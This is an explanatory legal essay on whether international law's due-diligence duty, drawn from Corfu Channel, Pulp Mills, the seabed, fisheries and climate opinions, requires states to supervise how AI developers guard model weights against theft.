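# How a state shows that it supervises the security of AI developers: vigilance, inspection and enforcement under international law

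## What does international law ask of a state when a private company creates the risk?

A state can be responsible to other states for harm that begins with a private company. The company's acts are not normally attributed to the state, but international law requires a government to make a reasonable effort to stop people and firms under its authority from injuring other countries. A government that makes too little effort commits its own wrong. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. In an early case, a private English yard built the raider *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and Britain let the ship sail. An arbitral tribunal held in 1872 that Britain, as a neutral, had not shown the diligence it owed the United States. Later courts applied the duty to embassies, smelter fumes, river pollution and deep-sea mining. Some lawyers now apply it to companies that build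 advanced AI, which must guard, among other things, the files that contain their models.

### What a thief gets

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training starts with billions of them, perhaps trillions in the largest models, set more or less at random. Over weeks or months, computers adjust them until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. The trained weights hold most of the value of an expensive training run, because the software that runs them is short by comparison and much of it is public. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, bought or rented.

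Some frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) publish their models' weights. Others keep the weights on guarded servers and let customers send requests over the internet. These developers can refuse a request, log what a customer does or close the account. A thief who has the weights avoids these controls, and can also cheaply train the model a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

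No one can recall stolen model weights or cancel them as a bank cancels a stolen card number. The weights keep working on any suitable machine, and the thief can duplicate them within hours. Because the developer still has its own copy, it may not notice the theft for some time.

A stolen model may harm people who live far from the company that developed it. For example, a criminal group or an intelligence service could use it to break into hospital networks in a third country. That country's government never had a chance to inspect or fine the developer, but the government of the state where the developer works did. If the injured state wants to complain to another state about the lax security, it has to complain to that government.

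### The company's failure and the state's failure

International law does not automatically treat a company's negligence as the government's. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state commits an international wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it at the time. The conduct of a state's own organs is attributable to it. Under Article 8, so is the conduct of private persons who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A developer that trains models for its own customers fits neither description, but one that carries out a particular job on a ministry's instructions might fit the second for that job.

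The Commission gives two reasons for keeping the rule this narrow. Responsibility should follow conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and people who act on their own account should count as autonomous. In 1923, assassins in Greece killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the Greek-Albanian border. The Commission recounts that the jurists consulted by the League of Nations advised that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. The killing was therefore not attributable to Greece, though any neglect by its authorities would have been.

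When private people seize an embassy, the seizure alone does not make the host state responsible, but the state's failure to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it does. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible on this basis for the inaction of its authorities when militants took the American embassy in Tehran. The International Law Commission notes that cases about omissions are at least as numerous as cases about positive acts, and that the two do not differ in principle.

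If a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's model weights, the theft is an act of that service's state. The state hosting the developer can still face a claim over what it neglected to do beforehand.

The Commission's rules also treat a state as a single person in international law, so the failings of a provincial or local authority count as failings of the whole country. Under the same rules, a state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own legislation. If international law does require inspections, it would seem that a state could not excuse a failure to inspect on the ground that its statute gave the regulator no right of entry.

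### Effort and outcome

Due diligence is a state's duty to make the effort that others can reasonably expect of it to prevent harm by people or companies under its jurisdiction. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European governments' legal advisers, Ridings (2025) quotes a fuller formula, under which the state must "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The effort required depends on the danger, the urgency, the technology of the day and the state's capacity.

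Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, meaning a duty to make proper efforts. *Handle with Care*, a chapter on due diligence and AI by Coco and Dias (2024), gives the duty to prevent genocide as an example. A state that does everything it can to stop a genocide has met that duty even if it fails. An obligation of result requires the state to achieve a specific outcome. If a state has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law, it breaks that promise by not enacting the law, however hard it tried, and no other state has to show that it suffered damage.

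Whether model weights were stolen does not show whether the host state was diligent. A determined attacker may beat good security and good supervision, and a year without a theft may mean only that nobody competent tried.

It is less certain whether a state can be in breach during that quiet year. On the usual understanding, a state can breach an obligation of conduct even if no harm occurs. But Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the general duties to protect other states only once the injury occurs. Brunnée, in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, describes a judgment of the International Court of Justice that supports their view. Costa Rica had built a road near a boundary river without first assessing its environmental impact. The Court found that it had breached the duty to carry out an assessment but not the duty to prevent harm, because nobody had shown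 significant harm to Nicaragua. Judge Donoghue objected that a careless state can be responsible from the planning stage, even if no damage occurs. The Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is closer to her view. In the passage Ridings cites, the Court wrote that a state that does not exercise due diligence in preventing significant harm to the environment "commits an internationally wrongful act". But the judges were writing about a harm already well under way, so the opinion probably does not settle the matter.

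This disagreement has limited practical importance for a government deciding how to supervise. Even on the stricter view, a court hearing a claim after a theft will examine what the state did beforehand, and by then the state cannot make up for inspections it failed to carry out.

The legal character of due diligence is also unsettled. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists three readings: a principle, a standalone obligation, and a standard for judging how well a state has performed some other obligation. On the third reading, a state that complains about stolen weights must first identify the obligation to which the standard applies. In 2025 the International Law Commission took up due diligence as a topic and put Ridings in charge of it. When the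 Commission debated her first report in July 2026, its member Mario Oyarzábal agreed with her that it was too early to say categorically whether due diligence is itself a primary obligation (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, 2026).

### Corfu Channel

The basic rule comes from the Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946, four British warships were sailing north between Corfu and Albania, through a channel the Royal Navy had swept for mines two years earlier. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and *Volage* struck another while towing it. By Britain's count, 44 people died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut loose 22 newly laid mines in the same channel.

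The International Court of Justice decided the case that followed, Corfu Channel, in its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*. The judges never found out who laid the mines. Britain blamed two Yugoslav ships and alleged that Albania had connived with them, but the evidence was not certain enough for the Court to accept so grave a charge. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must at least have known about the minelaying.

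The Court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the state cannot simply plead ignorance, and it may have to explain how it used its means of inquiry. Since a victim can seldom gather direct proof inside another country's borders, the Court allowed victims to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, so long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

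The Court had plenty of such evidence. Albania kept lookout posts above the strait and had fired towards British cruisers in May. The Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had needed between two and two and a half hours, and the nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts had a blacked-out motor ship, 27 metres long, sail near one of the posts. Observers heard the engine at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 570. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and it held Albania responsible because it had warned no one. The judges based the duty to warn on several principles, including every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

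UNIDIR draws two conditions from the judgment: the state knows of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state could actually prevent or reduce it. Applying these conditions to an AI developer takes some care, because Albania failed to warn ships already in sight, a much smaller task than supervising a company's security for years. Whether the duty extends to AI companies at all needs a separate argument.

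If a state is responsible only for what it "knowingly" allows, and that word requires actual knowledge, a regulator that never visits a developer is safer in law than one that visits and finds a security flaw. Albania lost largely because it had watched its coast so closely, and it would have been harder to hold responsible if it had posted no lookouts. Coco and Dias avoid this result by reading the rule to cover what a state should have known as well as what it did know. Oyarzábal also points out that due diligence has long been tied to the vigilance expected of good government, and that better technology raises the standard for what a state ought to know.

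Governments, however, have been wary of any duty to monitor everything. UNIDIR reports that a group of government-appointed experts at the United Nations wrote in 2021 that states should take feasible steps against wrongful cyber activity from their territory once they are aware of it or another state has notified them in good faith. The group did not ask states to monitor all such activity. That limit is sensible for a country's entire internet traffic but has much less force for a handful of companies known to the government whose product would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

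### Rules, monitoring and action

A government that wants frontier developers to guard their model weights has three separate jobs. It can adopt rules, such as a statute requiring each developer to restrict who may copy the weights. It can monitor compliance, for example by sending inspectors to check whether an ordinary employee can still copy them. And it can act on breaches by ordering the company to fix the fault, fining it, or suspending its permission to operate.

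Any of these can exist without the others. A legislature can pass a statute and never check whether companies follow it. Inspectors who cannot punish violations can only record them. A prosecutor who can seek heavy penalties but has no inspectors may learn of a breach only from news reports, after the model weights have been taken. Vigilance, in the sense that matters here, requires the state to monitor continuously whether companies obey the rules and to respond when they do not. A state engages in active supervision when it carries out or directs that work itself instead of relying on a company's promises.

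International law is clearest about a state's duty to adopt rules. Ridings explains that, in its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors. Beyond adopting rules, the standard is "vigilance" in enforcement, which the Court used in the Pulp Mills case of 2010 and the judges who advised on seabed mining adopted a year later. That standard doesn't specify how a state must monitor the companies that hold model weights, or what it must do when it finds that one of them has broken the rules. For example, it doesn't specify how many inspectors to hire, whether announced visits are enough, or how soon a penalty must follow a failed test.

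## What have courts required beyond passing laws?

Since 2010, international courts have defined most of the duty of vigilance in one judgment and four advisory opinions. The judgment bound only the two states in the case, and advisory opinions are not binding. Courts and government lawyers still quote all five as statements of existing law, and one court has sometimes clarified what another left vague. The cases concerned wood pulp, seabed minerals, fish and greenhouse gases. Private companies do much of the risky work in each field, and the judges had to decide what those companies' governments owe to other countries.

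### The mills on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In October 2003 Uruguay gave the Spanish company ENCE an environmental permit for a pulp mill on its side of the river, near Fray Bentos. In February 2005 it gave another to Botnia, a Finnish company. ENCE abandoned its site in 2006, but Botnia opened its mill in November 2007. By then Argentina had sued over both projects, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided the dispute in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010).

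The case rested on the Statute of the River Uruguay, a treaty the two countries signed in 1975. The treaty set up a joint commission, known by its Spanish initials, CARU, and a timetable for new works. A state that plans works liable to affect the river must first inform CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether they might significantly damage the other country. If CARU thinks they might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify its neighbour. The neighbour has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate. The neighbour may also inspect the works to see whether they match the plan.

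Article 41 of the treaty requires each state to protect the river from pollution by prescribing rules and adopting measures. Neither state may relax the technical requirements or penalties already in its law. The published English translation omits the word "adopting", which makes the measures seem like something a government writes down, as it does rules. The ICJ used the Spanish original, which requires a state both to prescribe rules and to take measures.

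### What the Court read into the treaty

The ICJ held that Article 41 requires due diligence. Argentina had argued that it imposed an obligation of result, so that pollution alone would put Uruguay in breach. In paragraph 197, the court said that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and measures, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring their activities. A state is responsible if it fails to take all appropriate measures to enforce its own regulations on an operator.

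Under Article 41, the rules a state adopts must conform to applicable international agreements and take account of guidelines from international technical bodies. CARU had set standards for the river's water quality but only a few general limits on what a factory could discharge. Uruguay filled the gap with a national decree and the conditions in Botnia's permit.

The Court also explained why rules alone are not enough. In paragraph 185, which concerns a neighbouring article of the treaty, it wrote that the two states must see to it that their measures are observed and enforced. It recalled its 1997 judgment in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, about a dam project on the Danube, where it had called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation has limits. The same reasoning would apply to any harm that a government cannot undo by paying compensation.

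Public agencies exercise administrative control by granting permits, collecting data, sending inspectors and issuing orders. The Court expressly mentioned private operators and gave one example of such control, monitoring.

The judges drew the words "vigilance", "control" and "monitoring" from the idea of due diligence, not from the text of Article 41, so later courts could apply the passage to other treaties. A state could still object that the ICJ was interpreting a treaty between two closely cooperating neighbours, with a shared river and a joint commission, and that states without such a treaty owe each other less. The Court partly answered this objection in paragraph 101, where it traced the customary rule of prevention to due diligence and the Corfu Channel judgment. That rule binds states without any treaty, and the Court described it as a duty to use "all the means at its disposal".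 But the paragraph concerns significant damage to another state's environment, and the Court did not say whether the rule covers other kinds of harm.

The Court also found that general international law requires a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project before it goes ahead if the project may do significant harm across a border. A state that skips the assessment has not exercised the vigilance that due diligence implies (paragraph 204). Each state decides what the assessment must contain, taking into account the size of the project and the harm it could do. Once operations start, monitoring of the project's effects must continue, where necessary for as long as the project lasts (paragraph 205).

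### How the Court judged Uruguay

Uruguay lost on the procedural claims. CARU had asked it several times for information about the mills, but Uruguay sent only a summary written for the public for ENCE's project and nothing for Botnia's. It issued both permits anyway and gave Argentina the impact assessments afterwards. It also authorised construction while the two governments were still negotiating.

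Uruguay answered that the companies' own representatives had told CARU about their plans before Uruguay issued the permits. The ICJ held in paragraph 110 that information from the companies could not replace information from the state. A state that owes a report to others therefore cannot rely on what a company has chosen to disclose. Uruguay also could not put its own permitting law ahead of its treaty obligations.

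The Court's only remedy for these breaches was to declare that Uruguay had committed them, which it treated as sufficient satisfaction for Argentina. It refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

Uruguay won on pollution, largely because of the documents it could produce. Botnia's permit required the company to meet CARU's standards, to use the best available techniques that the European Commission had described for the pulp industry in 2001, and to complete a plan for mitigation and compensation. CARU had no specific discharge limits for the substances in dispute, so the ICJ compared the mill's effluent with the limits in the permit and in Uruguayan law. Argentina objected that the mill lacked a third stage of wastewater treatment. The Court agreed that due diligence requires carefully examining the technology a plant will use, but found no evidence that this plant fell below the industry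 standard.

Phosphorus was a harder case, because the river contained more of it than Uruguayan law allowed. By Uruguay's figures, which Argentina did not dispute, about 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus entered the river each year, and the mill contributed some 15 tonnes in 2008. Uruguay's environmental directorate, DINAMA, had foreseen the problem in 2005 and accepted the discharge on condition of compensation for any excess. Botnia later made an agreement with the state water utility on treating the town's sewage. The Court considered this, the mill's tiny share and the high phosphorus levels before the mill opened, and found no breach.

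Uruguay could also produce measurements from sources other than the company. DINAMA sampled 16 sites independently of Botnia, and the water utility tested the river where Fray Bentos draws its drinking water. Botnia tested four sites and its own effluent. It reported to DINAMA and to the International Finance Corporation, an international lender that supported the project and had hired a consultancy to monitor the mill. Argentina's scientists sampled ten sites of their own. The ICJ weighed the data itself and gave less attention to how each side's experts interpreted them.

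Argentina wanted Uruguay to prove the mill harmless, arguing that the treaty takes a precautionary approach. The ICJ refused, holding that whoever asserts a fact must establish it, although the other side should cooperate by providing evidence it holds (paragraphs 162 to 164). Argentina also complained that Uruguay had far better access to the facts about the effluent. The Court saw no disadvantage, because Argentina had generated much data itself and could see Uruguay's reports, either during the case or in public sources. That reasoning makes sense for a river that both countries can sample, but less so where the evidence sits inside a company's guarded buildings and the regulator publishes nothing. A court would then probably have to rely instead on circumstantial evidence, as the Corfu Channel judgment allows.

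The most awkward reading for Uruguay came on 9 January 2008, two months after the mill opened. The effluent contained 13 milligrams per litre of AOX, a measure of chlorinated and similar organic compounds, against a limit of 6, but the permit allowed the company to average its results over a year. The ICJ said in paragraph 228 that it could not find a breach without convincing evidence of "a more enduring problem". It did not discuss how DINAMA, Uruguay's environmental regulator, responded to the reading. That omission is surprising for an obligation of conduct, because a regulator's response to a bad result is better evidence of its vigilance than the result itself. Argentina's main complaint was that the water had got worse, which may explain why the judges concentrated on water quality.

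In paragraph 265, the Court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had lacked diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. Pulp Mills is therefore better authority on what vigilance consists of than on how to test whether a state has shown it. Although Uruguay won on these points, paragraph 266 requires it to keep monitoring the mill and to ensure that Botnia complies with Uruguayan law and CARU's standards.

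### A state that vouches for a mining company

Less than a year later, another group of judges used paragraph 197 to address deep-seabed mining. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction "the Area". A company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining in the Area. It also needs a sponsoring state, which vouches for the company and must ensure that it follows the rules.

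In 2008 the Pacific island state of Nauru sponsored a company called Nauru Ocean Resources, assuming that it could keep its own liability small. It later asked the International Seabed Authority to seek legal advice on whether that assumption was right. Nauru argued that a sponsor of seabed mining might lose more than it has, whereas a country that allows mining on land generally risks only what it has. The Authority's Council put three broader questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which answered them in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

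The Convention gives sponsoring states the "responsibility to ensure" that companies comply. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so its rules apply to a mining company when a state uses its power over that company (paragraph 108). The Chamber took a middle course on violations by the company. It considered it unreasonable to hold the state liable for every violation, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributable to the state (paragraph 112). The judges found support in the French and Spanish texts, which use *veiller à* and *velar*, verbs that suggest watching over something. They thought these verbs convey the idea of diligence more clearly than the English "ensure".

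An annex to the Convention exempts a sponsoring state from liability for damage caused by its contractor if the state has adopted laws and regulations, and taken administrative measures, that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. The Chamber used this exemption to describe what diligence requires (paragraphs 119 and 120). A statute alone does not satisfy the exemption, because the annex lists administrative measures separately. The judges quoted paragraph 197 of the ICJ's judgment to explain what diligence in enforcement means.

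The Chamber also held that the diligence required depends on the risk of the activity and on current knowledge (paragraph 117). Looking for minerals is less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than extracting it, so a sponsor has to do more at each stage. The Authority's rules have also tightened over time. Its older regulations, on mineral nodules, required contractors to use the best technology available to them, while its newer regulations, on sulphide deposits, require best environmental practices. The Chamber held that the older regulations should be read in the light of the newer ones, unless there was a specific reason not to (paragraph 137).

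A sponsoring state also fails to be diligent if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient (paragraph 131). The Chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence in general, so the duty applies even where no regulation mentions it.

In its third question, the Council asked which measures a sponsoring state must take. In paragraphs 223 to 226, the Chamber found that it is not enough for the state to set out the company's obligations in an agreement with the company. Other states and the public might never see such an agreement, and they would find it hard to verify from public sources that the sponsor had met its obligations. A contract also binds only its two parties. The state needs laws, regulations and administrative measures that remain in force for as long as the company's contract with the Authority does. It must keep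 them under review, and they may not be less strict than the Authority's own rules. The Chamber suggested that national law might cover a company's finances and technical capacity, the conditions for sponsorship, and penalties.

The Chamber held that the general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to developed sponsoring states and to developing ones such as Nauru. Otherwise, companies from developed countries could set up subsidiaries in developing ones, obtain sponsorship there and face weaker controls. The judges warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" (paragraph 159), a phrase that recalls the flags of convenience under which shipowners register vessels in lenient countries. They allowed one qualification, which is that the precaution required of a state depends on its scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field (paragraph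 162). Under that test, a state's general poverty matters less than whether it has people who understand the industry.

### How much turns on "may include"

The Chamber said that the scope of a sponsoring state's laws and administrative measures depends on its legal system, and only that they "may include" enforcement mechanisms for active supervision of the company. A government could read this as permission to leave supervision out.

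Much else in the opinion counts against that reading. Administrative measures are compulsory under the annex, and they must be reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. A state that enacted a statute and then did nothing would fall short, whatever "may" means. The Chamber also quoted with approval the ICJ's statement that due diligence entails vigilance in enforcement and control over operators. It added that sponsoring states do not have absolute discretion over their measures, since they must act reasonably and in good faith. More plausibly, "may" lets a state choose how it supervises. It could put officials on the mining ship, demand a continuous feed of data or send inspectors at intervals, but it needs some way of finding out whether the company complies.

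The soft wording may also have a reason specific to the seabed. The Authority itself controls mining in the Area, and the Convention gives sponsoring states the subordinate role of assisting it (paragraph 102). The Chamber mentioned coordination with the Authority together with active supervision, and a sponsor that left certain checks to the Authority would only be avoiding duplicate work. Most industries have no international inspector, so if the national regulator does not inspect, no one does. The argument for compulsory supervision is therefore stronger in those industries than on the seabed. This is still an argument from context, because the Chamber did not write that a state must actively supervise.

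### Fishing fleets and the duty to investigate

The full Tribunal used firmer language four years later. A fisheries commission of seven West African states had asked what a flag state, the country that registers a vessel, owes to the country in whose waters the vessel fishes illegally. *ITLOS Advisory Opinion* (Stephens, 2015) describes a region where most fish stocks were already fully exploited or overexploited and illegal fishing was a serious problem. Becker (2017), in a case note named after the opinion, notes that it was controversial whether the full Tribunal, as opposed to its seabed chamber, could give advisory opinions. The Tribunal decided that it could and replied in *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission (SRFC)* (2015).

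The coastal state has the primary responsibility for stopping illegal fishing, because it can board, inspect and arrest vessels in its own zone, but this does not release the flag state from its own obligations (paragraph 108). The Tribunal considered the Chamber's account of the "responsibility to ensure" fully applicable to flag states, although it acknowledged that a flag state's relationship with a trawler is not entirely comparable to a sponsor's relationship with a mining company. It also quoted the ICJ's paragraph 197.

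In paragraph 138 the Tribunal left each flag state to decide what kind of laws and measures to adopt, but held that the state "has the obligation" to include enforcement mechanisms that monitor and secure compliance. The Chamber had said that a state's measures "may include" such mechanisms, and the Tribunal made them mandatory, at least for fishing. The same paragraph requires penalties to be sufficient to deter violations and to deprive offenders of what they gained.

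Article 94 of the Convention also requires a flag state to respond to complaints. If another state has clear grounds to believe that a ship is not under proper control, it may report the facts, and the flag state must investigate and, if appropriate, put things right. The Tribunal added that the flag state must tell the complaining state what it did (paragraphs 118 and 139). These duties may be the most useful part of the opinion for a government that supervises an industry other countries cannot see into, because they give outsiders a way to start an inquiry and a right to hear the result. But they are closely tied to Article 94, which obliges flag states to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over their ships, and a state could argue that nothing similar binds it for other businesses.

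Pulp Mills left some doubt about whether a single incident can establish a breach. The Tribunal held in paragraph 150 that the frequency of illegal fishing is not relevant, only whether the flag state took the necessary measures. This can be reconciled with the ICJ's refusal to find a breach from one day's reading if a pattern of violations serves only as evidence. Repeated violations suggest that nobody is supervising, but a single violation can lead to the same conclusion if it turns out that the state had no inspectors. The judges agreed unanimously on the flag state's obligations, and two of the twenty dissented from the answer on liability.

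The Tribunal also considered who is liable when states transfer their powers to an international organisation. Members of the European Union have transferred to it their competence over the conservation of sea fish, and the Union signs agreements that give their vessels access to foreign waters. National authorities still do much of the enforcement. The Tribunal held that under such an agreement the flag state's obligations become the Union's, and only the Union is liable if it fails to exercise due diligence. This ruling depends on special provisions for international organisations that join the Convention, so it does not settle who is responsible when the Union regulates other industries. It does suggest that governments cannot escape the duty by dividing the work between them.

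### The climate opinions

Both courts have since applied the same ideas to greenhouse gases, which come from more private sources than any government could inspect. A commission of small island states asked ITLOS what the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires of governments when emissions warm and acidify the ocean. In its opinion of May 2024, the Tribunal held that due diligence requires a state to have a national system, with legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and to exercise adequate vigilance to make that system function efficiently.

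The Tribunal described the standard as stringent because the science indicates a high risk of serious and irreversible harm. It also rejected the idea that an obligation of conduct must be easy to meet. States with fewer resources may do less, but they still have to do what they can. The Tribunal's findings on enforcement rested partly on separate articles of the Convention that oblige states to enforce their pollution laws. A state could argue that its duty is weaker where no such articles apply.

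The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 weakens that objection. The United Nations General Assembly had asked about states' obligations under general international law as well as under treaties. The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment requires a state to have rules that govern both private and public operators, and to back those rules with effective monitoring and enforcement. Under this account of due diligence, legislation alone is not enough, at least for environmental harm, even though the passage on responsibility for private emitters that Ridings discusses mentions only regulatory and legislative measures.

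### The common elements

Taken together, the five rulings ask for the following, though some of the demands have firmer support than others.

- The state puts binding rules into its own law. A contract with the company does not replace them.
- A public authority exercises administrative control over the company, private or not. The ICJ has required this under a river treaty and, in its climate opinion, has asked for monitoring and enforcement under customary law.
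- The state keeps monitoring for as long as the risky activity lasts. No court has held that it must collect its own data, but having them helped Uruguay.
- The state investigates credible complaints from other states and reports back to them. Of these rulings, only the fisheries opinion spells this out, and it relies on a treaty article about ships.
- The state acts on violations. All five rulings call for enforcement, but the requirement that penalties deter and remove the gain comes from the fisheries opinion.
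- The state does more where the danger is greater, and it revises its rules and its methods as knowledge and technology change.

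## Does the duty to supervise reach the security of AI developers?

No court has decided whether a state must supervise how a private company guards an AI model. The rulings on pulp mills, seabed mining, fishing and greenhouse gases explain what diligence involves once a duty exists, but an injured state would first have to show that an existing rule covers AI developers. Two customary rules might cover them, and human rights law offers a narrower alternative.

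### Which existing rule fits a theft

In a chapter from July 2021, Coco and Dias argue in detail that due diligence applies to AI. They describe a patchwork of duties to protect others, each with diligence as its standard, and build on their earlier article on cyber operations, *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021). They argue that international law applies to whatever technology people use, so no special treaty on AI is necessary. In one of their examples, companies in state A use facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B whose faces were missing from the training data, and state A should have known that this could injure B and its nationals. The chapter concerns the use of AI, so an argument about stolen weights has to extend its reasoning to theft.

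One of the two customary rules comes from the Corfu Channel case and forbids a state to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to another state's rights. The rule fits a theft of model weights awkwardly, because the thief copies the files in the developer's country but may then use them to attack a foreign hospital from servers anywhere. The developer's country is only where the thief got the tool. The *Alabama* also did its damage far from the yard that built it, but the arbitrators in that case applied neutrality rules that Britain and the United States had agreed on by treaty, and those rules required a neutral to stop such ships from leaving.

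The other customary rule, the duty of prevention, fits better. Coco and Dias call it the no-harm principle. It requires a state to prevent, as far as feasible, significant harm to people, property or the environment abroad when the harm originates in its territory. The activity may be lawful, and a risk of harm is enough to trigger the duty. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The International Law Commission also included activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. Keeping the weights of a dangerous model on a server could be such an activity, if a court accepts that harm done with a stolen copy originates with the developer.

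### Power and foresight

In the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, the arbitrator, Max Huber, derived a state's duty to protect the rights of others from its authority over its own territory. Estonia's government reasoned the same way in a 2021 statement, reproduced in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence*, a collection of official positions. On this reasoning, a state must act when activities on its territory harm others because it has the exclusive right to control those activities. This applies well to AI developers, because a foreign government can regulate what a developer sells in its market but cannot send inspectors into the developer's offices without the host state's consent.

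The duty to supervise is less clear when a company headquartered in one country keeps copies of its model weights in data centres in several others. The home state controls the company, but the data centres are under the control of the countries where they are located. Oyarzábal observes that a strictly territorial idea of due diligence may not suit activities as dispersed as those in cyberspace, and he asks the International Law Commission to address this. Until it does, each government can claim that another was better placed to inspect.

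A government can hardly call the theft of model weights unforeseeable. Several leading developers identify it as a risk in their published safety policies and promise stronger security as their models become more capable. Coco and Dias cite the Commission's view that a state must exercise diligence once scientific developments reveal a risk. A general warning like the developers' is probably enough for the duty of prevention, but under the Corfu Channel rule the state must have known, or had reason to know, of a particular harmful act.

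Coco and Dias also suggest that a diligent state might adopt clear regulations before it authorises a technology, assess the technology throughout its life, and investigate violations. They want a trusted body, ideally the public authority that grants the licence, to audit AI systems independently. They offer these measures as guidance for states on how AI systems behave, so extending them to the safekeeping of model weights is an inference from their reasoning.

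### Rulings about particular treaties

A government accused of poor supervision would probably first argue that it has signed no relevant treaty, whereas the pulp mill, seabed and fisheries rulings each interpreted a treaty. Kenny (2023) argues more generally that due diligence obligations are based on specific rules, and that the concept alone does not create binding duties for every field of activity.

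The International Court of Justice's climate opinion, which rests partly on customary law, partly answers this objection. Foster points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that customary rules on climate change will still bind the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect.

But the Court was describing a duty to prevent harm to the environment. Coco and Dias reply that the no-harm principle is older than environmental law and that early disputes concerned weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the Commission's work on the subject and whom they quote, wrote in 1983 that nobody had ever intended to confine the principle to ecology.

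This history supports a general duty to prevent serious harm across borders. It is weaker evidence that the duty includes all the requirements courts have since developed for factories and emissions, such as impact assessments and continuous monitoring. Oyarzábal urges the Commission to identify which elements belong to general law and which are too closely tied to one field, and warns that some might not carry over without "distortion". An injured state would therefore be better off arguing that the risk is grave and hard to reverse than that a data centre is legally the same as a pulp mill.

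### Physical harm and the stockpile problem

The Commission's 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm would suit the supervision of AI developers well if they applied. Article 3, which UNIDIR quotes, requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk of it. Article 5 calls for legislation and administrative action, including suitable monitoring mechanisms. Article 6 requires the state's prior authorisation for any covered activity. If the operator breaks the terms of the authorisation, the state must take appropriate action and, where necessary, end the authorisation. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments use parts of them as evidence of customary international law.

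However, Article 1 limits the articles to activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences". Much of the damage from a stolen model, such as fraud or the theft of records, would not be physical. Coco and Dias argue that the Commission chose this limit for practical reasons and that states have recognised other kinds of harm. Their examples include lost revenue, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating a population. Costa Rica's 2023 position expressly extends the customary duty to non-physical harm. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic take a similar position on due diligence in cyberspace, and the Czech government mentions interference with critical infrastructure.

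A claimant could also point out that the worst uses of a stolen model would do physical harm. A cyberattack that disables hospital systems can kill patients, and a capable model might help someone carry out such an attack or make a pathogen.

That answer is not enough to bring a theft within the 2001 articles. According to the Commission's commentary, the activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. For example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode, but they do not treat the later use of those weapons in war as a consequence of storing them. Model weights can't explode, so their danger lies entirely in what someone does with them. By the Commission's logic, a company's storage of weights falls outside the articles, even if a thief later uses them to kill many people.

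A claimant would then have to rely on the wider customary rule and use the articles only by analogy. The Commission adopted the physical limit to keep its project manageable and did not rule out duties beyond it. Few governments have stated the duty as broadly as Norway's, which wrote in 2021 that due diligence applies wherever hazardous activities create a risk of transboundary harm, "regardless of the nature of the activity".

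### The thief's own decision

After the lapse in supervision, a thief chose to steal and perhaps a second criminal chose to attack. The host state could argue that their choices, rather than its neglect, caused the injury.

Due diligence developed largely to deal with wrongdoing by third parties, so a claim against a state does not fail merely because a criminal directly caused the harm, as the Tehran embassy case showed. Ireland noted in its 2023 position that the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for a lack of vigilance towards rebel groups in Congolese territory that Uganda occupied. In both cases, however, the state failed to restrain people in territory it controlled. With AI developers, the state would have to make sure that a company secures technology useful to people who may never enter the country.

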